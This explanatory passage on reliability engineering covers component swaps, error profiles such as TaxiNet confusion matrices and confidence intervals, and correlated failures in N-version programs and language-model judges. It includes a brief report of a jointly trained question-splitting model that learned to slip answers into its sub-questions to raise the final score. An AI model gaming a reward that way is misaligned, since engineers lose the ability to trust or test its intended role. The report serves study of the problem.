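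The likely cause for cars is upstream error. If a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, a point 50 metres away has a disparity of 8. Underestimating both disparities by one pixel overestimates the distance to the near point by 0.3 metres and to the far point by 7 metres. A model trained on distance errors therefore concentrates on far points more than one trained on disparity errors. The new model's disparity error was lower than the old model's within 20 metres (1.21 against 1.32) but higher beyond that (about 1.2 against 1.1), and most cars were far away. Measuring error by distance before the swap would have revealed the problem.

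That explanation does not work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new model was better. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose shapes were now noisier, and this probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, the system scored higher with the new upstream model than with the old one, at 34.20 versus 30.53 for Point-RCNN and 46.14 versus 44.10 for Frustum PointNet. The Point-RCNN score was still no better than the original system's 34.42.

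### Swapping one part of a language-model pipeline

In systems built from large language models, by contrast, the parts exchange text, and the downstream model is usually a general-purpose one that follows a prompt, so it has not trained on the upstream model's errors. But engineers write and adjust each prompt while watching how a particular model responds, which can also create entanglement.

Whether a newer model improves a system can depend on the prompt. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) kept each prompt the same while changing the model that graded how relevant a passage was to a search query. They then compared the grades with human ones. When the prompt asked for the grade directly, replacing GPT-4o Mini with the newer GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.8% to 35.6% on one set of queries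 and from 60.3% to 38.7% on another. When the prompt made the model rate how well the passage answered each of several fixed questions, the same replacement raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1% on the first set and from 50.4% to 51.4% on the second.

A higher average can also hide new errors. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite replaced version 3.1, agreement under the direct prompt rose, but 5.7% of grades went from right to wrong. That share was 28.0% for the switch to GPT-5 Mini and 2.3% for the small step from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8. Chance explains little of this, at least for the Gemini Flash models, whose average scores barely changed when the researchers repeated the runs.

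Choosing the best model for each stage does not guarantee the best pipeline. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (Sharma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that turns a written request into an optical chip layout. The researchers tested seven models, then gave each stage the model that had been most accurate there. The overall success rate did not rise, and the stage that selects components from a library did worse than when one model ran every stage. In several trials, the model at that stage could not fit the previous model's output into the required template. The researchers report no figures for this comparison. Their ranking of models also had a weakness, because each trial stopped at its first serious error. A model that failed the hard requests early could therefore look good at a late stage, where only easier requests remained.

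Changing a single prompt can also have a large effect. *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measures how much accuracy pipelines lose at the interfaces between their stages on mathematics problems. Rewriting one stage's instruction raised one model's loss from 4.5 to 36.5 percentage points. The paper also tests a repair in which one stage is shown the original problem again. For all seven models tested, this worked better for the stage after the interface that lost information than for the stage before it. On one of the two benchmarks, showing the problem to the earlier stage was worse than no repair, again for all seven models.

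Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, report a similar reversal in a customer-service agent with four stages: rewriting the request, planning, choosing a tool and replying. Choosing the tool caused the most failures. But when they added five worked corrections to that stage's prompt, the overall failure score rose for two of three agents, by 0.24 and 0.68, and hardly changed for the third. Yoon and Kim suggest that the later stage had adapted to the usual mistakes in tool choice. However, replacing the chosen tool with the ideal one lowered the failure score by about 2 for both agents on which they tried it. This counts against their explanation, because a stage adapted to those mistakes should have done worse without them. The corrections may instead have made the tool choice worse, in which case they did not improve that part.

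Many assistants retrieve documents and have a language model answer from them. Better retrieval usually improves the answers, but often by less than the retrieval scores improve. In *Out of Style* (2025), adding a component that reorders the retrieved passages improved retrieval by 7.40% on the original queries and 16.56% on reworded ones, while answers improved by 1.83% and 8.50%. A similar change in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) helped more. The answers' accuracy score rose from 32.9 to 38.9, and the rate of made-up content fell from 18.5 to 12.2. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) offers a reason for such differences, which is that retrieval scores predict answer quality well when they reward the information the answer needs, and less well in complex pipelines. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the upstream error grows when the retrieval test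 and the answer test reward different things.

Some of the reversals in such studies are noise, since a language model can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, gave office agents libraries of written instructions. Over 18 comparisons, 553 failures became successes and 324 successes became failures. But they ran each task only once with each library and once without, so nobody knows how many results would have flipped on a rerun with no change.

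### Joint training, retraining and regression tests

*Joint training* adjusts all the parts together to improve the final result, so that each part adapts to the others. Wu and colleagues list several reasons why it is often impossible. An outside supplier may own one of the models, or the training data may sit in different data centres. Some models need retraining every few hours, which is impractical for a large language model. One upstream model may also serve thousands of downstream models with conflicting requirements.

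Joint training can undermine the separate roles of a system's parts. In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026) trained a pipeline in which one model splits a question into simpler ones and a much weaker model answers them. Training rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of sub-questions that already contained the answer, from 14% to 60%. A penalty that kept the first model to its role removed 86% of the accuracy gain. In a second pipeline, a model was supposed to answer from a retrieved passage. When passages were altered to imply the opposite answer, training reduced the share of cases in which the model followed them from 86% to 54%, close to the 51% expected of a model that ignores the passage. Such a system may score well today but fail when its documents change. Its parts also no longer do the jobs that engineers would test them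 for.

*Retraining the downstream parts* takes fewer resources and leaves the upstream part unchanged, but it did not fix the car detectors. Engineers also cannot retrain a supplier's closed model, though they can rewrite its prompt. *ADOPT* (2025) presents a method that adjusts all of a pipeline's prompts together, since prompts that work well alone can work poorly in combination. This is difficult because engineers usually have correct answers only for the whole task, not for each step.

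In *system-level regression testing*, engineers run the whole system on a fixed set of cases after each change. They do not need access to any model's training. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running these tests whenever the model, a prompt template, the ranking of retrieved documents or much of the document collection changes. The tests can detect when improving one part has made the system worse, but they do not fix the problem, and a small set of cases can miss rare failures.

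Engineers cannot always respond to a failed test by keeping the old model. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), suppliers of closed models withdraw them roughly every 12 months, which forces every product built on them to switch to another model. While both versions are available, a system could send the cases most at risk of getting worse back to the old one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tried to predict these cases from signals such as the new model's confidence and the difference between the two versions' outputs. No signal was best for every task and every update, and computing the signals requires internal values that closed models do not provide.

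The tests may also contain a learned part. Many teams use a language model to grade answers, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. A new version of the grader can change the test results even if the system under test is unchanged.

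## Measuring how a component errs

An average score can hide the errors that matter most to the rest of a system, as the new depth model's average hid its larger errors on distant cars. Under Premise 3, engineers must be able to combine evidence about the components into a bound for the whole system. One accuracy figure per component is not enough for that, so they need an *error profile*, a record of how often a component makes each kind of error in each situation. A useful profile also states the test's operating conditions, the number of cases behind each figure and how long errors tend to last.

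### TaxiNet

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network from the aircraft maker Boeing, meant to keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway. The network takes each camera image of the taxiway and estimates how many metres the aircraft is to the left or right of the line and how many degrees its heading differs from the line's direction. A controller uses the two estimates to steer.

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested the network on 11,108 images with known positions and headings. Its estimates were off by an average of 1.185 metres in position and 7.86 degrees in heading. Both averages look harmless, because the aircraft had to stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of the line's direction.

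The controller in the researchers' analysis uses only coarse categories, so they sorted the network's outputs into five categories for position and three for heading. A heading counts as straight if it is within about 11.7 degrees of the line's direction, and otherwise as left or right. The network chose the correct category for 62.39% of positions and 69.99% of headings. The table gives the results for heading.

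| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

A table of this kind, with a row for each true situation and a column for each output, is a *confusion matrix*. Dividing a count by its row total gives an estimated conditional probability, which is the probability of an output given the true situation:

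P(read as straight | truly straight) = 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675.

The same calculation gives 95.7% for recognising a left heading and only 51.6% for a right one. The average of 69.99% hides this difference and depends on how often each heading occurs in the test set. With equal numbers of all three headings, the average would be 71.6%, and with only right headings, 51.6%. The conditional probabilities do not depend on this mix, so engineers can use them for a taxiway where the mix is different.

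The kind of error matters too. When the network classifies the aircraft as on the centre line and heading left, the controller turns it right. If the aircraft is actually heading straight, this turn takes it off course, but the controller may still correct the mistake. If it is actually heading right, the turn takes it past the 35-degree limit. The network classified a right heading as left in 10.7% of cases, and never classified a left heading as right.

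For position, the asymmetry is reversed. The network recognised 65.8% of positions slightly to the right of the line and 36.8% of those slightly to the left. It did worst near the left edge, 4.8 to 8 metres from the line, where its most common output, in 38.2% of images, was that the aircraft was in the centre. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that the network does not make the blatant error of confusing one side of the line with the other, although their table contains eight such images, fewer than one in a thousand.

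### Bright and dark images

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided Boeing's images by lighting. The network's accuracy on heading was 91.25% in bright images and 53.87% in dark ones. The overall accuracy of 69.99% is an average over a test set in which about 43% of the images were bright, so it does not describe either condition.

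The lighting also changed which errors the network made. When the aircraft was on the centre line and heading straight, the network was correct in 964 bright images and classified the heading as left in 44. In dark images, it was correct in 499 and classified the heading as left in 621. When the aircraft was on the line and heading right, the network was correct in 258 bright images and classified the heading as straight in three. In dark images, it was correct in 84 and classified the heading as straight in 188 and as left in 23.

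In the dark, the network is biased towards outputting "left". This probably accounts for part of its 95.7% success with left headings, since that output is correct whenever the aircraft is heading left. Păsăreanu and colleagues had suggested that the camera's position might cause the asymmetry. The later figures suggest that darkness is a large part of the cause, perhaps together with the camera's position.

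Watson and colleagues therefore make a separate profile for each operating condition. An expert decides which conditions to distinguish and supplies test images for each. The method treats the error probabilities as fixed within a condition, so dusk needs its own profile unless the expert counts it as dark. Each additional condition divides the images into smaller groups, which makes the estimated probabilities less certain.

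### How certain a measured rate is

The estimate of 0.675 comes from one sample of 7,035 images, and another sample would give a slightly different one. A *Clopper-Pearson interval* gives the range of true probabilities that are reasonably compatible with the count. At 95% confidence, the lower limit is 0.664, the probability at which a count of 4,748 or more would occur 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is 0.686, the probability at which a count of 4,748 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. For an aircraft near the left edge, the network was right in 101 of 398 images, and this smaller sample gives a wider interval, from about 0.21 to 0.30.

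When a profile has many cells, some of their intervals will miss the true value by chance. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the permitted risk among the cells. For example, to be 95% confident that all 20 intervals in a profile are correct, engineers calculate each one at 99.75% confidence, which makes the intervals wider.

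Researchers used a driving simulator to test whether a learned detector's measured detection rates could predict how often an emergency brake would stop a car safely. They drove the car towards a stationary Toyota 500 times, recording 181,000 detector outputs and the true distance for each. They sorted the outputs into distance bands and used the detection rate in each band to predict how often the car would stop safely from 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 of 500 test drives at that speed. The ranges predicted from the measured rates alone never contained the true probability of stopping safely, whatever the width of the bands.

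Clopper-Pearson intervals fixed this only when the bands were narrow. In a wide band, the detector may do much better at the near end than at the far end, and an interval for the average does not cover that difference. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore widened each interval by an estimate of how much the detection rate changed within its band. The predicted range then contained the true probability for every band width they tried, although wide bands made it rather imprecise.

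A Clopper-Pearson interval assumes independent cases, but the 181,000 outputs came from only 500 drives, and successive images from one drive look much alike. The outputs therefore contain less information than 181,000 independent cases would.

### Errors that last

An error rate per image also leaves out whether errors occur singly or in long runs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car approaching a stopped car. A tracker remembers the objects that the detector has found, so a single miss is harmless. The tracker loses the stopped car only after nine consecutive misses, and five more, for a total of 14 in a row, lead to a crash.

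Two detectors that each miss the stopped car in 10% of images have the same accuracy, 90%, but can differ greatly in how likely they are to miss it in 14 given consecutive images. If the misses are independent, the chance is 0.1¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9¹³, or about 2.5%.

How long a detection error lasts can matter even when the missed object reappears. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated highway drives in which the car's perception system lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds. The car began braking 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the drives ended in a collision. The controller had treated the returning vehicle as a new object, much as Uber's software discarded an object's history when its label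 changed.

Engineers need continuous recordings to measure persistence, for example by estimating how often one miss follows another. The TaxiNet tables count separate images, so they do not contain this information. Using a separate profile for each lighting condition recovers some of it, because an aircraft that starts taxiing in the dark usually stays in the dark. Pooling bright and dark images in one profile amounts to assuming that the lighting is chosen again at random at every moment.

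### Which errors matter to the task

A heading table cannot record every kind of error that detectors in road vehicles make. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists late recognition, missed objects, wrong labels, drifting positions, phantom objects and whole regions that the system fails to observe. Counting these errors is not enough, because a missed car in the next street and a missed car directly ahead would count the same.

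Some recent measures weight errors by their consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each missed or falsely detected object. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below its thresholds for a critical error, so most errors in a plain count would have little effect. *EPSM* (2025) combines the risks from errors in detecting objects and lanes into one score, because the two can depend on each other. On a set of accident scenes, it identified dangerous errors that the usual accuracy scores missed.

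These measures bring the component's test closer to the system requirement, but they do not replace tests of the whole system. They score an error by the traffic situation in which it occurred, but in a closed loop even a small error can change the situation that follows.

### Unrepresentative tests and empty cells

All of these probabilities assume that the test images resemble those the component will meet in use. Păsăreanu and colleagues state this assumption and call relaxing it a challenge for future research. Confidence intervals do not correct for a mismatch, because they account only for chance in drawing the sample. If no test image shows a wet taxiway, the interval does not apply to wet taxiways, however many images there are.

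Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, offer a way to check before deployment whether error probabilities estimated in one environment still hold in another. They build a profile of intervals for these probabilities in the first environment, then collect labelled data in the new one. For each cell, they generate many sets of error probabilities plausible given the new data and calculate what share of them falls inside the old intervals. A share near zero means that the old profile does not fit the new environment.

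They tried this on a simulated agent that moves towards a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. Four data sets from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, and ten from shifted environments all scored 0. However, the shifts were large. The agent always reached its target in the original environment, but only about half the time or less in the shifted ones. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not be sure whether the old profile still applied.

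The score is the median over all cells, which Peper and colleagues chose because cells with little data would otherwise lower it. The score can therefore stay high when the profile has become wrong in almost half the cells, and those may be the dangerous ones. Their formal guarantee applies to a stricter version of the score that uses the worst cell.

A closed loop creates another problem because the component's errors lead it into situations that are rare in the test set. Boeing trained TaxiNet mainly on aircraft following the centre line, and only 1,027 of the 11,108 test images show an aircraft more than 4.8 metres from it. But each steering error can take the aircraft further from the line, where the network is less accurate and the intervals are wider.

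One remedy is to collect a fixed number of cases for every cell, however rare it is in normal use. In a second experiment, Peper and colleagues divided the positions and speeds of a simulated car into 1,008 cells and collected 100 estimates in each. This is easy in a simulator but much harder with an aircraft. Collecting cases this way also doesn't reproduce the circumstances that lead to a situation in normal use. For example, an aircraft that drifted to the edge because of glare may still be facing the glare when it gets there.

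Rare errors can also leave cells empty. The network never read a left heading as right in 2,101 images but, as with the 299 simulated approaches without a collision, the true error rate could still be above zero. The upper end of the 95% interval is 0.18%. At ten images a second, that rate would produce about one error a minute while the aircraft was heading left. For an empty cell based on the 398 images near the left edge, the upper end is 0.92%.

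Păsăreanu and colleagues left the empty cells out when they calculated confidence intervals for the whole system, because including those cells made the calculation too slow. In the one case where they could calculate the intervals both with and without the empty cells, the results hardly differed, but that case covered only three time steps. They also suggest analysing the network itself to prove that certain errors are impossible, which would justify a zero in the profile.

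Collecting more data is the obvious alternative, but precision is expensive. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, use a standard bound on the number of independent samples needed to estimate a probability to within ε, with a risk β of being wrong:

N ≥ ln(2/β) / 2ε².

With β at 0.1%, an estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points requires 381 samples, and one accurate to within 0.1 points requires 3.8 million. The researchers took two hours to run 381 simulated taxiing trials with a different network for the same task. At that speed, 3.8 million trials would take more than two years.

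### Error profiles for language models

Language models can have error profiles too. The best-developed examples concern models that judge the work of other models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes such a judge by two probabilities. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. Engineers estimate both from a set of answers that people have labelled. If a share θ of all answers is correct, the judge accepts a share

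p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose that a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones. If half the answers are correct, the judge will accept 55% of all answers, and reporting that figure as the accuracy would overstate how well the system performs. Engineers who have estimated the judge's two acceptance rates can use them to correct the figure to 50%, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty in both rates.

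Two probabilities may still be too few to describe how a component errs. *trajectory-judge* (2026) measures how well judges detect different kinds of fault in AI agents' work. When an agent had used the wrong tool, a judge that saw only the outcome detected the error in 34% of cases, with a 95% interval from 22% to 48%. A judge that checked each step detected it in every case, with an interval from 93% to 100%.

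The direction and spread of an LLM judge's errors matter as well as their average size. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which evaluates Russian-language models, points out that an average error of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2 can mean a judge is wrong by one point half the time or by two points a quarter of the time. Its confusion matrices showed that the project's own judges tended to give lower scores than human experts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends also checking whether a judge's decisions change when engineers reword its instructions. It warns against relying on reliability statistics from psychological testing, because they depend partly on which answers the judge scored.

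The rows of the table are harder to define for a language model than for TaxiNet. Position and heading are numbers, and the width of the taxiway determines their limits. Texts have no such categories, and a language-model judge may do well on short records of an agent's work and badly on long ones. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that engineers cannot, in general, apply error rates measured on one agent's records to another agent. It proposes correcting a judge's scores only where the labelled examples cover the new agent's behaviour, and reporting a range of possible values elsewhere. People would also check a random sample of the judge's decisions. The proposal has not yet been tested on real agents with live language-model judges, which the paper names as the next step.

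## Errors that occur together

An error profile describes one component, so engineers who want a figure for the whole system have to combine several. Premise 3 is that they can. But profiles measured separately do not show whether two components fail in the same cases. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the system needs all of its components to work or only one.

### Bounds that need no independence

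Suppose one component works in a share p₁ of cases and another in a share p₂, so they fail in shares of 1 − p₁ and 1 − p₂. If they never fail in the same case, the share of cases with some failure is the sum of these two, and any overlap makes it smaller. Both components therefore work in at least 1 − (1 − p₁) − (1 − p₂) of cases, which equals p₁ + p₂ − 1. They also cannot both work more often than the less reliable one does, so

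p₁ + p₂ − 1 ≤ P(both work) ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

The lower limit is an instance of the *union bound*, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities.

Suppose a system needs all ten of its components, and each works in 99% of cases. If their failures are independent, the system works in 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%, of cases. In the worst case, no two failures coincide and the system works in 90% of cases, so an engineer who wrongly assumes independence overstates its reliability by at most 0.4 percentage points. If the failures coincide, the system works more often than the engineer expected, in up to 99% of cases. The worst-case limit becomes useless when there are many components. With 100 of them, the system works in 36.6% of cases if failures are independent, but the worst-case limit is zero.

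The same assumption can be badly wrong for components in parallel. The radar and camera from the first section each missed 1% of vehicles, so the assumption gives a joint miss rate of 0.01%. If both sensors missed the same vehicles, the true rate would be 1%, which is 100 times higher, and the second sensor would detect no vehicles that the first had missed.

The worst case is even worse for majority voting among three components. If each component fails in 1% of cases and the failures are independent, at least two fail together in 0.03% of cases. If the failures are correlated, the vote can be wrong in up to 1.5% of cases, which is more often than any single component, because the three failure rates add up to 3% and a wrong majority requires only two failures. This happens when each pair fails together in 0.5% of cases and all three never do.

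### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In *N-version programming*, separate teams write the same program, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Its advocates expected large gains in reliability because they assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

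Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million random cases. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

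The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults affected more than one program. Several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, and more than one forgot that the angle can be 180 degrees as well as zero. This mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times. Independent failures at those rates would almost never coincide in a million cases, but the first version also failed in all 37 cases where the second did. All the shared faults found in the first analysis involved programs from both universities, so the programmers' different backgrounds did not prevent them.

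Algirdas Avizienis, who helped propose N-version programming, and three former students objected to the experiment. They argued that the task was too small, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. They added that their own experiments had found few shared errors. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that those experiments had counted identical faults in the code and had never tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, developed with a process close to the one the critics recommended, tested for such shared failures and again found that the programs did not fail independently. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged in their original paper that the result might not extend to other tasks.

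Redundancy reduced failures in both experiments. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average failure rate was 0.07% for a single version and 0.004% for a majority vote of three. In the NASA study, voting reduced the rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. However, if Knight and Leveson's programs had failed independently at their measured rates, a vote of three would have failed, on average, about once in a million cases. The usual calculation would therefore have predicted an improvement by a factor of more than 600, but voting made the system nearly 20 times more reliable.

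In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, against 115 expected. The most common mistake was again geometrical. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle.

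Voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, mostly by removing the effect of the worst programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. But voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the programs in a group share, and among the programs in each of the three languages, there were also 419 cases in which at least two failed together.

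### Language models that make the same mistakes

Different language models also share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On another, they did so 42% of the time, against 13%. Errors matched more often between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. This correction is necessary because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong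 on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. They summarised each panel of n judges by its *effective size*, the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally precise:

effective size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

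where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, and these were small ones.

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective size | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
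| Those 3 and 3 Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from different companies, but all three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weak models to the six-model panel more than doubled its effective size, a measure of how little the judges' errors overlap, because weak and strong models erred on different pairs. A panel of poor judges can also have a large effective size, and the three strong models alone voted more accurately than all eleven.

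When models make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it appears. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors had been independent. Their unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 99.99% expected from independent judges of the same quality. Some of the 51 may be disputable, because the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

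Other results are more encouraging. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer for 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that when three leading models were used as checkers, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. Even a low overlap can exceed what independent errors would produce. For example, two checkers that each err independently on 10% of items would share only about 5% of their combined errors.

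### One model checking another

Many systems use one language model to check the output of another. The previous section described such a judge by the probability that it accepts a correct answer and the probability that it accepts an incorrect one. The second probability depends on which model wrote the incorrect answer.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Then 97.6% of the accepted answers are correct. But suppose the engineers measured that 20% on other models' mistakes, and the checker accepts 60% of this model's mistakes because it would have made them too. Then only 93.1% of the accepted answers are correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement over the original 90% the *verifier gain*. In this example, it falls from 7.6 to 3.1 percentage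 points.

They measured this gain for 37 models on nine sets of tasks. It was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from another model family. Models that solved the tasks better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. *Verification Mirage* (2026), which tested models on questions about medical images, found that all six checkers accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models.

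The benefit of adding a second company's model is less clear. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in documents and code written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. The study was small, and Song had to discard some unreliable records.

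Adding checkers cannot remove errors that all of them miss. If all the checkers miss the same 10% of a model's errors, and each independently catches 80% of the rest, one checker leaves 28% of the errors, two leave 13.6% and three leave 10.7%. Adding more of these checkers never brings the figure below 10%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. A different kind of checker, such as a program that runs the code or looks up the quoted source, can bring the figure below the limit.

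### Common causes

When one event or condition makes several components fail, engineers call it a *common cause*. Redundancy works well against physical wear because two identical pumps seldom wear out at the same moment. But a design fault is present in both from the start, as the NASA study *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out. A harsh environment can also make redundant hardware fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

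Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses a simple model of a common cause. With probability π, a case defeats every component. Otherwise each of the m components fails independently with probability α, so

P(all m fail) = π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

Suppose a shared cause makes all components fail together in 0.1% of cases (π), and each component also fails independently in 0.9% of cases (α). Each component then fails in about 1% of cases. Two fail together in 0.108% of cases and three in 0.1001%, so adding the third component reduces joint failures very little. Reducing π would help far more.

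*Weather* can be a common cause of errors even if the components share no parts. In the braking system of Vin and colleagues, the laser's guarantee does not hold in rain and snow, and the camera may also detect less in those conditions. Suppose it snows 10% of the time, and two detectors each miss 0.1% of vehicles in clear weather and 9.1% in snow. Each misses 1% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind of weather, both miss 0.083% of vehicles, which is about eight times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the overall rates. Engineers can avoid this underestimate by calculating the joint rate separately for each condition and then averaging, provided they have listed the conditions that matter.

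Shared sensors remove redundancy, since two detectors that use one camera both fail when mud covers the lens. A shared definition can have the same effect on two programs. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two programs, written in different languages, that checked the published figures of a satellite catalogue. They agreed on seven counts, but three were wrong, one by more than a factor of four. Both had imported the same list of constants, which gave the wrong meaning for a status code in the source.

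Shared training data is a plausible cause of the errors that language models have in common, but the evidence is indirect. Hossain and colleagues found that strong models from different companies were about as correlated as models from the same company, but their experiment did not identify the reason. In *LLMs as a Jury*, the genuine cases of unanimous error came from a shared convention or rule of thumb, such as a standard assumption in a chemistry calculation, rather than from arithmetic slips.

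A bad condition also lasts, so it can spoil many successive readings of one component. The formula for effective size applies here too, with readings in place of judges. Ten readings whose errors have a correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones, so having a run-time guard wait for several readings to agree may help little in fog. A test can also be effectively much smaller than it looks. The braking experiment with 181,000 detector outputs had 362 outputs per drive. If the errors within a drive had a correlation of 0.1, the data set would be equivalent to fewer than 5,000 independent outputs.

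### Estimating joint failures

Engineers can measure dependence between components' failures only by running the components on the same cases. They then usually compare the observed number of joint failures with the number expected if the failures were independent. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, the expected number is F₁F₂/T.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, made this comparison for programs that 12 models wrote for 224 problems. They also found that voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the figure was below 30%.

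Comparing components two at a time is not enough for a system with three or more. Suppose three detectors each miss 20 of 1,000 vehicles, and each pair has 10 of those misses in common. If the 10 vehicles are the same for every pair, all three detectors miss them. If each pair shares a different 10, no vehicle is missed by all three. Which case is better depends on how the system combines the detectors' outputs. A system that needs only one detection misses 10 vehicles in the first case and none in the second, while a majority vote misses 10 in the first and 30 in the second.

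Chen found a gap of this kind among 67 language models. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted that all 67 would fail on about 2% of a set of 330 mathematics problems. In fact, all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Because that count is small, the 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

The main difficulty is that tests record few joint failures, especially in systems that depend on such failures being rare. If two detectors each miss 1% of vehicles independently, a test of 10,000 cases will contain about 100 misses by each but only about one joint miss. Even if the test found no joint misses, the true joint rate could still be 0.03%, three times the rate under independence.

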